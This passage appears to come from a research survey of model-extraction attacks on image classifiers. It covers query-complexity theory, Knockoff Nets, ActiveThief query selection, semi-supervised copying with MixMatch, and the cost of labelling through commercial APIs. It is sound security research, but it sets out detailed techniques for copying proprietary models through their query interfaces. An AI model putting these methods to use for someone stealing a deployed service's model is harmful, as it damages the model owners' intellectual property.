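Deep networks may well resemble the interval more than the threshold. Their decision boundaries can bend independently in different places, so an answer that locates the boundary near one photograph may not locate it near another. Proofs in active learning usually track the set of models still consistent with the answers and show that each query shrinks it. Chandrasekaran's team found the effect of a query on this set too complicated to analyse for deep networks. They also warn that queries chosen for one model class may work poorly for another, which matters to an adversary who does not know the victim's architecture.

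A floor on the copy's error also limits how much choosing queries can save. If even the best candidate disagrees with the victim on a share ν of inputs, the worst-case lower bound is about Vν²/ε² queries for active learning, compared with Vν/ε² for random queries. Choosing queries could then reduce the number needed by a factor of about 1/ν, or 20 for a floor of 5%, but the exponent would stay at 0.5.

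Services that explain their decisions can make the boundary much easier to find. Gaikwad copied a logistic regression that predicts income from census data. With 1,000 random queries, the copy disagreed with the victim on 2.4% of inputs when the service returned only labels. This fell to 0.1% when the service also returned a counterfactual, the nearest input that would have received the opposite label. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) derives how many such queries recover a linear model exactly, and notes that the number of queries needed for complete extraction is unknown for many other model classes.

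### Networks that are provably hard to extract

The problem with the narrow interval gets far worse in many dimensions. Jagielski and colleagues prove that functionally equivalent extraction of some two-layer networks of width 3k takes on the order of p^k queries, where p is the number of values each input feature can take, even if the victim returns logits. One such network uses three ReLUs to make a spike at a single value of one feature, does the same for k features, and has a second layer that produces a non-zero output only when all k spikes coincide. The output is then zero except on a fraction p^(−k) of the input space.

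With 8-bit pixels, p is 256. For k = 10, the network has only 30 hidden units, but there are 256¹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, combinations. At a million queries a second, trying them all would take 38 billion years.

But a copy that always returns zero would agree with this victim on all but one in 10²⁴ random inputs. The theorem rules out a guarantee of perfect equivalence for every network, but it has no bearing on how many queries a copy needs to reach 95% fidelity on ordinary photographs.

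Jagielski's team also cite a result that does concern fidelity. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) studies networks with random weights and units that output only +1 or −1. Jagielski's team report that any statistical-query learner needs exp(O(h)) samples to learn such a network of depth h, so the number of samples grows exponentially with depth. A statistical-query learner works only from averages over the data, each known to within a small error. Gradient descent is usually counted as one because it follows average gradients.

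The difficulty arises because random layers push similar inputs apart. If the cosine of the angle between two inputs is c, one layer changes it to (2/π) arcsin c on average. A cosine of 0.9 therefore falls to 0.71, 0.51, 0.34, 0.22 and 0.14 over five layers. In a deep enough network, two almost identical inputs produce unrelated outputs, and the network's correlation with any fixed function becomes exponentially small. The signal in the learner's averages is then smaller than their error. Das's team also trained copies of random networks with modern methods, and success fell sharply with depth. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the team's proof covers only units with two possible output values, and gives another exponential lower bound for random deep networks.

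### Why trained networks are different

A useful classifier has to give similar photographs the same label most of the time, or it would fail on new ones, so it cannot behave like a deep random network. The owner's training run is also evidence that the task is learnable, since gradient descent reached the victim's accuracy from a finite set of labelled examples. An adversary with similar data could expect to reach about the same accuracy, though reproducing the victim's mistakes may be harder. Jagielski's team add that natural inputs occupy a small part of the input space, which makes high fidelity on them much easier to achieve than equivalence on every possible input.

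A trained victim can be hard to copy if the adversary sees only the answers it gives after training ends. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) analyses sparse parity, a task in which each input has n bits and the label depends on whether k particular bits contain an even or odd number of 1s. A partly trained network's answers correlate with each of those k bits, which helps a copy find them, but the correlation fades as the network improves. If the finished network's loss is about n^(−c), a copy of fixed width needs at least on the order of n^min(2c, k−1) samples, so a better victim can be harder to copy.

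Copies trained on the victim's earlier checkpoints avoid this problem, and *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) uses a finished network's internal layers to similar effect. Someone who can only send queries has no access to the checkpoints or the internal layers.

Bounds on distillation often assume more access than an adversary has. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) proves that about ln(1/δ)/ε samples are enough whenever the source model can be distilled to arbitrary accuracy, regardless of the size of the model class. For 1% disagreement (ε = 0.01) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is about 300 samples, ignoring constants. But the learner in this theorem is given the source model's weights and uses samples only to find out which inputs occur. An adversary who sees only labels has to solve a PAC learning problem. *Towards Distillation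 Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that distillation with access to the weights is never harder than PAC learning, because the learner could ignore the weights and use the model only to label inputs.

Being able to choose queries can also make up for not having the model's weights. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, build on the observation that a much simpler table, one of low rank, closely approximates the table of a language model's log-probabilities with text beginnings as rows and possible continuations as columns. Models with this property can encode problems that are hard to learn, such as noisy versions of parity, but the paper proves that an efficient algorithm can learn any such model if it can query for logits. The result does not cover services that return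 only text.

### Queries from the wrong distribution

The PAC guarantees assume that the copy will be tested on the same kinds of inputs as the adversary's queries. An adversary who queries with unrelated photographs has no such assurance. The domain-adaptation bound of Shai Ben-David and colleagues covers this case. If d_Q is the copy's disagreement with the victim on inputs like the queries, and d_T its disagreement on the inputs the victim was built for, then

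d_T ≤ d_Q + Δ + λ

Two models from the class may disagree with each other more often on one of the two kinds of input than on the other. Δ is the largest such difference for any pair. λ is the smallest value of d_Q + d_T that any single model in the class can achieve. More queries reduce d_Q but don't change Δ or λ.

Since this is an upper limit, a large Δ allows a lasting error but doesn't guarantee one. The error does last in one version of the threshold on a line. Suppose the victim's threshold is 0.8, its users send numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the adversary queries only below 0.5. Every answer is 0, so every threshold from 0.5 upwards fits the answers perfectly. A copy that puts its threshold at 0.5 disagrees with the victim on 30% of users' inputs, however many queries the adversary makes. Here λ is zero and Δ is 0.5.

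Shafran and colleagues use another simple case to show when unrelated queries do help. Their victim separates two classes with a straight line, y = αx, and only the stretch from x = 20 to x = 80 matters for its task. If the same line continues outside that stretch, two data points from anywhere are enough to find α. If the boundary follows a different line on each side, the adversary has to estimate five parameters and needs at least six points, including some from the middle stretch. Likewise, unrelated photographs can reveal how a victim behaves on its own task only to the extent that the same features determine its answers to both kinds of input.

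Partial overlap removes the floor but requires more queries. If a share q of the queries comes from the victim's real input distribution, d_Q is at least q times d_T, so d_T is at most d_Q/q. When the class contains the victim, this multiplies the sufficient number of queries by about 1/q. Shafran's team estimate that a random input has a one in ten million chance of falling in the relevant region for CIFAR-10 models, and a one in ten thousand chance for models trained on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. At that rate, querying CIFAR-10 models with random images would take ten million times as many queries as using real ones.

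### Predicted and measured exponents

Gaikwad measured extraction curves for seven logistic regressions, using random queries and labels alone. Each copy was also a logistic regression, so the copy's model class contained the victim, and the PAC bound gives an exponent of 1. Gaikwad predicted about 0.5 because training minimises the logistic loss and does not directly minimise the number of mismatches. Six of the fitted exponents were between 0.32 and 0.80, and the seventh was 1.12.

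For deep networks, Jagielski's team report the fidelity of copies trained on 250, 1,000 and 4,000 labelled queries. Fitting a power law with no floor to these figures gives the exponents below for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Case | Exponent | Queries needed to halve the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, class contains the victim | 1 | 2 times as many |
| Theory, class does not contain the victim (excess only) | 0.5 | 4 times |
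| Logistic regressions, median of seven | 0.60 | 3.2 times |
| SVHN copies | 0.49 | 4.1 times |
| CIFAR-10 copies | 0.47 | 4.4 times |
| SimpleNet copies, from the worked fit | 0.44 | 4.8 times |

The deep networks' exponents are all close to 0.5, but they do not confirm the theory for a victim outside the class. The SimpleNet copies had the same architecture as their victim, so their class contained the victim. Gradient descent may fail to find the models that would match the victim best.

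The budgets may also have been too small for the faster rate to appear. Gaikwad's copies of the income model disagreed with it on 34.2% of inputs after 5 queries, 19.2% after 50, 9.5% after 200, 2.4% after 1,000 and 0.5% after 5,000. The exponents between successive budgets are 0.25, 0.51, 0.85 and 0.97, so disagreement falls at close to the theoretical rate of 1 only at the end, with about 70 queries for each of the model's weights. The SimpleNet copies had fewer than one query per hundred weights even at the largest budget.

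Someone assessing a deployed network should therefore extrapolate from its measured exponent rather than assume an exponent of 1. Cutting disagreement from 10% to 1% would take ten times as many queries with an exponent of 1, but about 190 times as many with SimpleNet's exponent of 0.44, assuming disagreement does not level off before reaching 1%.

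## Experiments that query with real images

Theory shows that a copy trained on images from the wrong distribution may stay wrong however many queries the adversary makes, but it doesn't show how large the error will be. Orekondy and colleagues measured this error in *Knockoff Nets* on image classifiers of realistic size, and other researchers have reused their setup since. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it for one of its two attacks.

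### Unrelated photographs

The team trained four victims, each named after its dataset. All were ResNet-34 networks that started from ImageNet weights.

| Victim | Task | Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 kinds of object | 23,300 | 6,400 | 78.8% |
| CUBS200 | 200 bird species | 6,000 | 5,800 | 76.5% |
| Indoor67 | 67 kinds of indoor scene | 14,300 | 1,300 | 74.9% |
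| Diabetic5 | 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 34,100 | 1,000 | 58.1% |

The adversary's images came from four sources. One was the victim's own training set. Two were public collections unrelated to the victim: 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, and 550,000 Flickr photographs in 600 categories from OpenImages. The fourth pooled the public collections with all four victims' training sets, for 2.2 million images. The victims returned full probabilities, and the copies were also ResNet-34s with ImageNet weights.

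The table gives each copy's accuracy when the adversary picks images at random, with that accuracy as a proportion of the victim's in brackets. The last three columns are for 60,000 queries.

| Victim | Victim's training set | Everything pooled | ImageNet | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 82.6% (1.05) | 76.6% (0.97) | 75.4% (0.96) | 73.6% (0.93) |
| CUBS200 | 70.3% (0.92) | 68.3% (0.89) | 68.0% (0.89) | 65.6% (0.86) |
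| Indoor67 | 74.4% (0.99) | 68.3% (0.91) | 66.5% (0.89) | 69.9% (0.93) |
| Diabetic5 | 54.3% (0.93) | 48.9% (0.84) | 47.7% (0.82) | 47.0% (0.81) |

With unrelated photographs, the copies reached between 0.81 and 0.96 of their victims' accuracy. The choice of public collection made little difference. OpenImages did nearly as well as ImageNet, even though the victims had been trained on ImageNet before specialising. Some of the remaining differences may be noise, since a score on Indoor67's 1,300 test images has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

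Stating a copy's accuracy as a share of the victim's makes the Diabetic5 copies look better than they are. The test set had 200 images of each of the five grades, so guessing would score 20%. The copy made with ImageNet photographs has 82% of the victim's accuracy but only 73% of the victim's margin over chance. For the other three victims, guessing would score below 2%, which hardly affects the comparison.

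The training-set column uses far fewer queries than the others because the number of training images is limited. For the bird classifier, querying with 6,000 training images produced a better copy than querying with 60,000 ImageNet photographs. Pooling did not help much either, although the pool contained those 6,000 images. A uniform draw of 60,000 from 2.2 million would include only about 160 of them. The adaptive version of the attack tries to find the useful images.

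Orekondy's team plotted extraction curves for budgets of up to 100,000 queries. The copies start near chance, improve steeply over the first tens of thousands of queries, and then level off, usually below the victim's accuracy. Atli, Szyller and colleagues replicated the work in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), training new victims on the same datasets and querying them with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The Caltech256 copy reached 72.2% accuracy against the victim's 74.6%, and the CUBS200 copy 70.9% against 77.2%. That is 0.97 and 0.92 of the victims' accuracy, compared with 0.96 and 0.89 in the original study at 60,000 queries. This rough comparison suggests that two-thirds more queries added very little. The Diabetic5 copy reached only 0.75 of its victim's accuracy, below the original 0.82, but the two teams prepared that dataset differently.

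### Learning classes that are missing from the queries

A copy of the bird classifier has to recognise 200 species, but ImageNet has categories for about 1% of them. For every pairing of victim and image collection, Orekondy and colleagues calculated the share of the victim's classes that also appear in the collection. For Caltech256 it was 42% with ImageNet and 44% with OpenImages. For Indoor67 it was 15% and 6%, and for Diabetic5 it was zero.

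Overlap was a poor guide to the copy's accuracy. The bird copy reached 0.89 of its victim's accuracy with almost no overlap, and the Indoor67 copy did slightly better with the collection that shared fewer of Indoor67's classes. Atli's team also copied a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign, which they say shares no labels with ImageNet. The copy scored 94.8%, compared with the victim's 98.1%.

One reason is that the measure counts only identical categories. ImageNet lacks most of the 200 species but has plenty of other birds, including goldfinches, juncos and indigo buntings. When the victim gets a photograph of a species outside its list, it still spreads its probability over the 200 species and gives more to those with a similar beak or plumage. The copy can learn about these features from the probabilities without seeing those species. Diabetic5, whose copies did worst, is the only victim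 for which the public collections contain nothing similar.

Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, tested this on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. They deleted all images of certain classes from the queries and measured how many test images of those classes the copy still classified correctly. In a stricter version, they also deleted every image that the victim assigned more than a 10% probability of belonging to a deleted class.

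| Classes deleted | Deleted classes recognised | Recognised in the stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 75.5% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 16.9% |

In the last row, the adversary queried with only shirts and bags, yet the copy recognised more than two-thirds of the trousers, dresses, coats, shoes and other items. Most of this accuracy came from ambiguous images, such as a shirt that the victim gave some probability of being a coat. Without them, the figure falls to 16.9%. When only one class was missing, removing the ambiguous images as well made little difference. The copies rarely predicted a missing class, but those predictions were usually correct. With one class and its ambiguous images removed, 98.9% of them were.

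However, query images can be too similar to one another to be useful. Atli and colleagues queried their other four victims with the retina photographs from Diabetic5 and got copies with accuracies between 3.9% and 41.9%. A varied collection can also underrepresent some classes. When they sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it labelled relatively few of them as deer or horses. The copy was 79% accurate on horses, compared with 96% for the victim, and 84% accurate on deer, compared with 95%. On cats, it was only three points behind. Average accuracy can therefore hide poor accuracy on some classes.

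### What the ImageNet weights contribute

In all of Orekondy's main results, both the victim and the copy started from ImageNet weights. Two later experiments dropped these weights, one for the victim and the other for the copy.

Atli's team replaced two of their victim models with small networks trained from scratch, one with five layers for traffic signs and one with nine for CIFAR-10. They then repeated the attack with the same ImageNet photographs.

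| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pre-trained | 98.1% | 94.8% | 0.97 |
| Traffic signs, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 94.6% | 88.2% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 0.73 |

The from-scratch victims also differed in architecture and training method, so the loss of shared weights may not explain the whole drop. Changing only the architecture had a much smaller effect, as copies of the pre-trained victims lost only about five points when they used a different pre-trained architecture. The attack also weakened when the victims returned only hard labels, mostly for victims with hundreds of classes.

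Zhang and colleagues instead varied the copy's starting weights. Their Caltech256 victim was 78.4% accurate. With 10,000 queries drawn from Caltech256 itself, a copy that started with weights pretrained on ImageNet reached 78.1%, while the same architecture with random starting weights reached 20.1%. A copy that starts from random weights needs many more queries. Against an ImageNet victim with 84.5% accuracy, such a copy reached 18.1% after 100,000 queries and 77.8% after a million.

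They conclude that shared weights give the adversary significant prior knowledge of the victim. At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. A network with random weights has to learn edges, textures and shapes from the queries, and 10,000 photographs are not many for this, wherever the labels come from. A network trained from scratch on the true labels would have done poorly too, but they report no such network for comparison.

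The two explanations can be tested with a pre-trained copy of a from-scratch victim, which should do well if general visual features matter most and badly if the copy needs the same features as the victim. The results of Oliynyk and colleagues favour general features when the queries resemble the victim's task. With 45,000 images of the same ten kinds of object, their pre-trained ResNet-18 copies reached 0.95 and 0.96 of the accuracy of two from-scratch victims, and 0.94 of the accuracy of a pre-trained one. Shared features may still matter when the photographs are unrelated to that task, as they were for Atli's team, because two networks built on the same features are likely to respond in similar ways to objects that neither has learned to classify.

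The query counts on the horizontal axis of these curves don't include the more than a million labelled photographs used to train the copy's starting weights. Good public weights exist for everyday photographs. For specialised data with no public network to start from, an adversary would probably need far more queries than these curves suggest.

### Images from the victim's own task

Most adversaries know what task the victim model performs, so they can collect relevant images. Someone copying a classifier of animals and vehicles can use pictures of animals and vehicles, which need not otherwise resemble the victim's training images. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, only 18% of the earlier studies they examined had tried such problem-domain data, although it is easy to collect.

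One experiment compared problem-domain data with original data at equal query budgets, using CINIC-10 as the problem-domain source for a CIFAR-10 victim. The table shows results for ResNet-18 copies of a ResNet-34 victim that was trained from scratch and has an accuracy of 93.61%. The victim returned only hard labels.

| Queries | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, CINIC-10 | Fidelity, original data | Fidelity, CINIC-10 |
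|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.31% | 71.32% | 82.50% | 71.49% |
| 5,000 | 89.11% | 82.19% | 88.54% | 82.24% |
| 10,000 | 92.01% | 84.83% | 91.01% | 84.69% |
| 20,000 | 93.35% | 87.32% | 92.40% | 87.52% |
| 45,000 | 95.29% | 89.43% | 93.40% | 89.64% |

At the largest budget, a copy made with problem-domain images is about six points less accurate than one made with original images. The copy made with 5,000 CINIC-10 images is about as accurate as the one made with 1,000 original images, and the copy made with 45,000 is about as accurate as the one made with 5,000 originals. The adversary needs roughly five to nine times as many queries to reach the same accuracy.

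The two fidelity curves have nearly the same shape. At every budget, the CINIC-10 copy disagrees with the victim on 1.55 to 1.70 times as many test images as the copy made with original data. A power law fitted without a floor has an exponent of about 0.26 for both curves. If CINIC-10 had a higher floor, this ratio should grow with the budget, as the part of the disagreement that more queries can remove shrinks. The ratio does not grow for this victim. For the pre-trained ResNet-34, it rises from about 1.5 at the two smallest budgets to about 1.8 at the three largest, which may be an early sign of a higher floor.

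These figures may somewhat overstate how well problem-domain data works. CINIC-10 combines the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 with 210,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs, and Oliynyk's team do not report removing the CIFAR-10 images. If those images were left in, roughly a fifth of the problem-domain queries were original data or very close to it.

When the query budget is equal and small, images from the right domain produce a more accurate copy than unrelated ones. In one attack listed by Oliynyk and colleagues, 8,000 hard-label queries gave 59% accuracy with original images and 31% with unrelated ones. Some earlier researchers had concluded that an adversary hardly needs images from the right domain. Correia-Silva's team copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.3% accurate, and the copy reached 94.0% with unrelated photographs but only 90.0% with problem-domain images. However, Oliynyk and colleagues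 point out that the unrelated photographs took 3.4 million queries and the problem-domain images only 269,000.

### Copies that beat their victims

With 45,000 original images, the copy in the table above was more accurate than the network it copied. Orekondy's Caltech256 copy was also more accurate than its victim, by 3.8 points, when the adversary queried with the victim's training set. The team attributes this to soft labels, which can keep a network from fitting its training images too closely.

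The CIFAR-10 copy learned from hard labels, so that explanation cannot apply to it. A more likely explanation is that the victim's answers were nearly all correct, because networks make very few mistakes on their own training images. An adversary who queries with those images gets back the labels that the owner started with. The copy is then another network trained on the owner's data, and it can be more accurate than the victim if it has a better architecture or starting weights.

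A comparison across victims supports this. Oliynyk and colleagues used the same ResNet-18 copy, with 45,000 queries, against three victims of different quality:

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, original data | Copy's accuracy, CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 95.28% | 87.59% |
| ResNet-34 from scratch | 93.61% | 95.29% | 89.43% |
| ResNet-34 pre-trained | 97.14% | 95.39% | 91.44% |

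The victims' accuracies span more than five points, but the copies made with original data are within 0.11 points of one another, as one would expect if all three victims had given those images their true labels. With CINIC-10 images, most of which the victims had not trained on, a better victim produced a better copy, presumably because it made fewer labelling mistakes. The copies made with original data also reproduced only 23% to 44% of their victims' errors on test images, which is unsurprising if the transfer set contained few labelling errors.

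The Caltech256 result probably has more than one cause. Orekondy's team trained every copy with the same settings, and their CUBS200 copy scored six points below its victim even though it was trained on the victim's own training images. If those settings suited some datasets better than others, that could explain part of both differences.

### Whether the victim supplies more than labels

Unlike Oliynyk, Shafran and colleagues trained a copy on true labels for comparison. This comparison is the main evidence for their view that querying a victim model mostly saves a well-supplied adversary the work of labelling, and that researchers have exaggerated the threat from extraction.

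In one experiment, the adversary had a random part of the victim's training set. For a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.54% accuracy, 10% of the set (5,000 images) produced a copy with 79.21% accuracy, and 50% produced one with 92.09%. The adversary then trained copies on the same images with three kinds of label: the victim's full probabilities, its top class alone, and the true labels. All three gave nearly the same accuracy and training speed. The results were similar for BERT, a language model, on the MNLI sentence task.

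They also tested how much unrelated images help by having each adversary fill the rest of a 50,000-query budget with images from other sources. This improved performance by up to 50% for an adversary with only 500 original images, but by at most 1.4% for one with 25,000. Soft labels were somewhat better than hard ones when the adversary had little original data and the other images were very different from it.

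The team also tested why unrelated images help, by modifying the victim to give plausible but useless answers on them. If the modified victim's confidence in an answer was above a threshold, it returned that answer. Otherwise it returned a made-up set of probabilities associated with the nearest of several stored reference points. Similar images therefore got similar false answers, which the adversary could not easily tell from real ones. The accuracy of copies that depended on unrelated images then fell to about that of copies made with the original images alone, or below it, as expected from the team's straight-line example.

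The comparison of labels is limited because the adversary queried the victim with the victim's own training images. The victim's answers on those images would be close to the true labels anyway, so it is hardly surprising that the three kinds of label gave similar copies. A fairer test of what a victim can add would use a victim trained on much more data than the adversary has.

Jagielski and colleagues ran such a test on a victim model trained on a billion Instagram photographs. Its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images for which the correct class was among its five most likely, was 97.2%. The adversary had ImageNet's training photographs without their labels and queried the victim with either a tenth of them, about 130,000, or all 1.3 million. For comparison, the team trained the same architectures on the same photographs with ImageNet's own labels.

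| Copy | Photographs | Top-5 accuracy, ImageNet labels | Top-5 accuracy, victim's answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 81.86% | 82.71% | 0.85 points |
| ResNet-200 | 10% | 83.50% | 84.81% | 1.31 points |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 92.45% | 93.00% | 0.55 points |
| ResNet-200 | 100% | 93.70% | 94.26% | 0.56 points |

Copies trained on the victim's answers did better than copies trained on human labels in every case. Fidelity rose slightly more than accuracy, by 0.7 to 1.4 points. The team consider the improvement significant for a task with a thousand classes.

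However, the gain is small compared with the effect of more photographs. Going from a tenth of ImageNet to all of it raised top-5 accuracy by about ten points with either kind of label. The victim was trained on a billion images, but if each doubling of the data contributed equally to that increase, its answers at the smaller budget would help only about as much as 20% more labelled photographs for the ResNet-50 and 35% more for the ResNet-200. The true figures are probably lower, because accuracy usually rises faster at small budgets.

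Shafran's team are therefore right that a well-supplied adversary gets mostly labels, but those labels can still cost far less than human ones. Orekondy and colleagues report that commercial image-recognition services charge $1 to $2 per thousand queries, or 0.1 to 0.2 cents per answer, against about 4 cents for a human label. At those prices, labelling 130,000 photographs would cost $130 to $260 through a service and about $5,200 through human annotators. The saving would be even larger for medical images, where Shafran and colleagues accept that the victim may be the cheapest source of labels.

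## Experiments on getting more from each query

An adversary with a fixed number of queries can still improve the copy by choosing inputs more carefully, training on extra images that the victim never labelled, or using a service that gives fuller answers. Each of these could change any of the three constants in the fitted formula, d(B) = d∞ + cB^(−α). A smaller c shifts the curve to the left, reducing the number of queries needed for every accuracy level by the same factor. A larger α makes the curve steeper, so the saving grows with the query budget. A smaller d∞ raises the accuracy that the copy approaches as the number of queries grows.

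### Choosing the queries

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, used the partly trained copy to choose the next queries. Their attack, later known as ActiveThief, starts with a random batch of queries from a large pool of images and trains a copy on the answers. The copy then classifies every image left in the pool, without querying the victim, and a selection rule uses these predictions to pick the next batch. The adversary sends that batch to the victim, trains a new copy on all the answers so far, and repeats. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the team used 2,000 for a validation set and 1,000 for the random start, which left 700 for each of ten rounds.

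They compared several rules for selecting images to query. Uncertainty selection takes the images for which the copy's predicted probabilities have the highest entropy. A prediction of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 has an entropy of 1.08, against 0.39 for 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so the adversary would query the first image. However, the most uncertain images may resemble one another, which makes some of the queries redundant. K-center selection avoids this by repeatedly taking the image whose predicted probabilities lie farthest from those of every image already chosen, but these varied images may improve the copy little. Adversarial selection calculates how small a change to each image would alter the copy's answer, and picks those needing the smallest change because they lie near the copy's decision boundaries. The team also combined the last two rules by shortlisting the images nearest a boundary and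 then using K-center to pick a varied set from them.

The victims were four small classifiers that returned hard labels. The pool held 100,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs, and each copy had the same architecture as its victim. The table gives fidelity for random selection and for the combined rule, and its last column gives fidelity when the entire pool was queried.

| Victim | Random, 10,000 | Combined, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 | Combined, 30,000 | All 100,000 |
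|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.64% | 95.40% | 97.36% | 98.18% | 98.81% |
| FashionMNIST | 62.36% | 73.51% | 71.57% | 83.38% | 84.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.75% | 61.52% | 76.82% | 78.36% | 81.57% |
| Traffic signs | 67.72% | 70.79% | 83.84% | 86.71% | 91.42% |

The combined rule was best in 13 of the 20 victim-budget pairings, and K-center was best in five. Plain uncertainty selection did worse than random selection in six pairings. The gain depended heavily on the victim. For FashionMNIST, 10,000 chosen images produced a better copy than 30,000 random ones. For CIFAR-10, the combined rule with 20,000 queries did about as well as random selection would with 23,000.

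Some of these differences may be noise. The combined rule's fidelity on FashionMNIST fell from 83.24% at 20,000 queries to 80.83% at 25,000, then rose to 83.38% at 30,000. If results can vary by two or three points, the 1.5-point gain on CIFAR-10 could be noise, but the 12-point gain on FashionMNIST is too large to be explained by noise.

Between 10,000 and 30,000 queries, the combined rule's curve was steeper than the curve for random selection for three of the four victims. For example, the exponents were 0.42 against 0.26 for FashionMNIST and 0.52 against 0.41 for CIFAR-10. This would be expected if a better copy is better at ranking the pool. The advantage disappears by the time an adversary has queried all 100,000 images, because the transfer set is then the same whatever the order. Choosing from a fixed pool therefore lets the copy approach its final accuracy with fewer queries but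 doesn't raise that accuracy. On FashionMNIST, 30,000 chosen images brought the copy within a point of the accuracy it reached with all 100,000.

Smaller batches can also help, though they require more training. When the team doubled the number of rounds to 20 but kept the budget at 10,000 queries, fidelity on FashionMNIST rose from 73.51% to 78.84%. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, it rose by less than a tenth of a point.

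*CEGA* (2025), which selects queries for graph networks, summarises this work as showing that 10% to 30% of the pool is enough for a high-fidelity copy. The lower end of that range is optimistic, since the best CIFAR-10 copy there agreed with its victim on only 64.20% of test images. Shafran and colleagues note that active learning studies report smaller savings than extraction studies, and argue that access to original data accounts for most of the improvement in both.

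The adaptive version of *Knockoff Nets* supports their argument. Orekondy and colleagues gave each image in the pool a category, such as its ImageNet label, and arranged the categories in a tree. At each step, the attack picks a category by descending the tree at random, queries the victim with images from it, and calculates a reward r from the answers. It then updates a preference score H for the category:

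H ← H + a (r − r̄)(1 − π)

Here r̄ is the average recent reward, π is the probability that the attack would pick the category, and a is a step size that shrinks each time the attack picks it. The attack becomes more likely to pick a category again when its reward is above the recent average.

The team tried three rewards. The certainty reward is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities, which is 0.5 for the bird photograph with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The diversity reward favours classes that have been rare in recent answers, and the loss reward favours images on which the copy still disagrees with the victim. Certainty worked best when the pool contained the victim's training data. This reward uses the victim's confidence, whereas uncertainty selection uses the copy's, so the two are not opposites. A victim tends to be confident about images from its own task, so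 high confidence helps the adversary find them. Rewarding the victim's uncertainty did worse because it led the attack to irrelevant images.

The next table shows how many points of accuracy adaptive sampling added to random sampling at 60,000 queries.

| Victim | Everything pooled, including victim's data | ImageNet | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | +6.1 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| CUBS200 | +6.4 | +1.7 | +4.5 |
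| Indoor67 | +8.0 | +3.4 | +0.3 |
| Diabetic5 | −0.6 | −3.1 | +0.7 |

When all the datasets were pooled, the adaptive attack on the bird classifier needed 10,000 queries to reach 68.3% accuracy, while random sampling needed 60,000. But the pool included the victim's 6,000 training images, and the category tree had a separate branch for each source dataset. The attack could do well by learning to favour the bird branch, and 10,000 queries are more than enough to cover that branch. A copy trained on those 6,000 images alone reached 70.3%, so most of the sixfold saving probably came from finding the victim's training images.

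When the pool held only unrelated photographs, the gains were mostly small. The clearest gain was on CUBS200 with OpenImages, where the adaptive attack needed a third fewer queries to reach 57% accuracy. At 60,000 queries, accuracy on Diabetic5 fell with two of the three pools, although Orekondy's team describe the improvement as consistent across victims. They say the Diabetic5 victim's predictions were confident for every image, which left the attack with no useful signal.

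In the pooled case, adaptive sampling reached an accuracy that random sampling cannot match with any realistic number of queries, because random sampling finds so few of those 6,000 images.

Later methods refine how the adversary ranks images. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes two of them. Army of Thieves trains several copies and queries the images on which they disagree. AugSteal combines selection with filtering and image augmentation for victims that return only hard labels. Selection still needs a reasonable first copy. When Oliynyk and colleagues applied selection to generated images, it helped at 10,000 and 20,000 queries but gave mixed results at 1,000 and 5,000, which they attribute to a first copy too poor to rank images.

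### Unlabelled images and ready-made features

An adversary with 50,000 images and a budget of 250 queries would normally train only on the 250 images the victim labels. Semi-supervised learning uses the others as well. Jagielski and colleagues did this with MixMatch, in which the partly trained copy predicts labels for the images not sent to the victim. MixMatch averages the copy's predictions over several altered versions of an image, such as shifted or mirrored ones, and sharpens the average with a temperature below 1. With a temperature of 0.5, average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The copy then trains on the victim's answers and its own predictions together, using blends of two images with their labels mixed in the same proportion. One answer from the victim can therefore affect how the copy labels many similar images.

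The victims were 97.36% accurate on SVHN and 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of their copies.

| Dataset | Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Ordinary | 79.25% | 89.47% | 94.25% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |

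On both datasets, MixMatch with 250 queries beat ordinary training with 4,000. Fidelity improved just as much, from 53.61% to 88.79% on CIFAR-10 at 250 queries.

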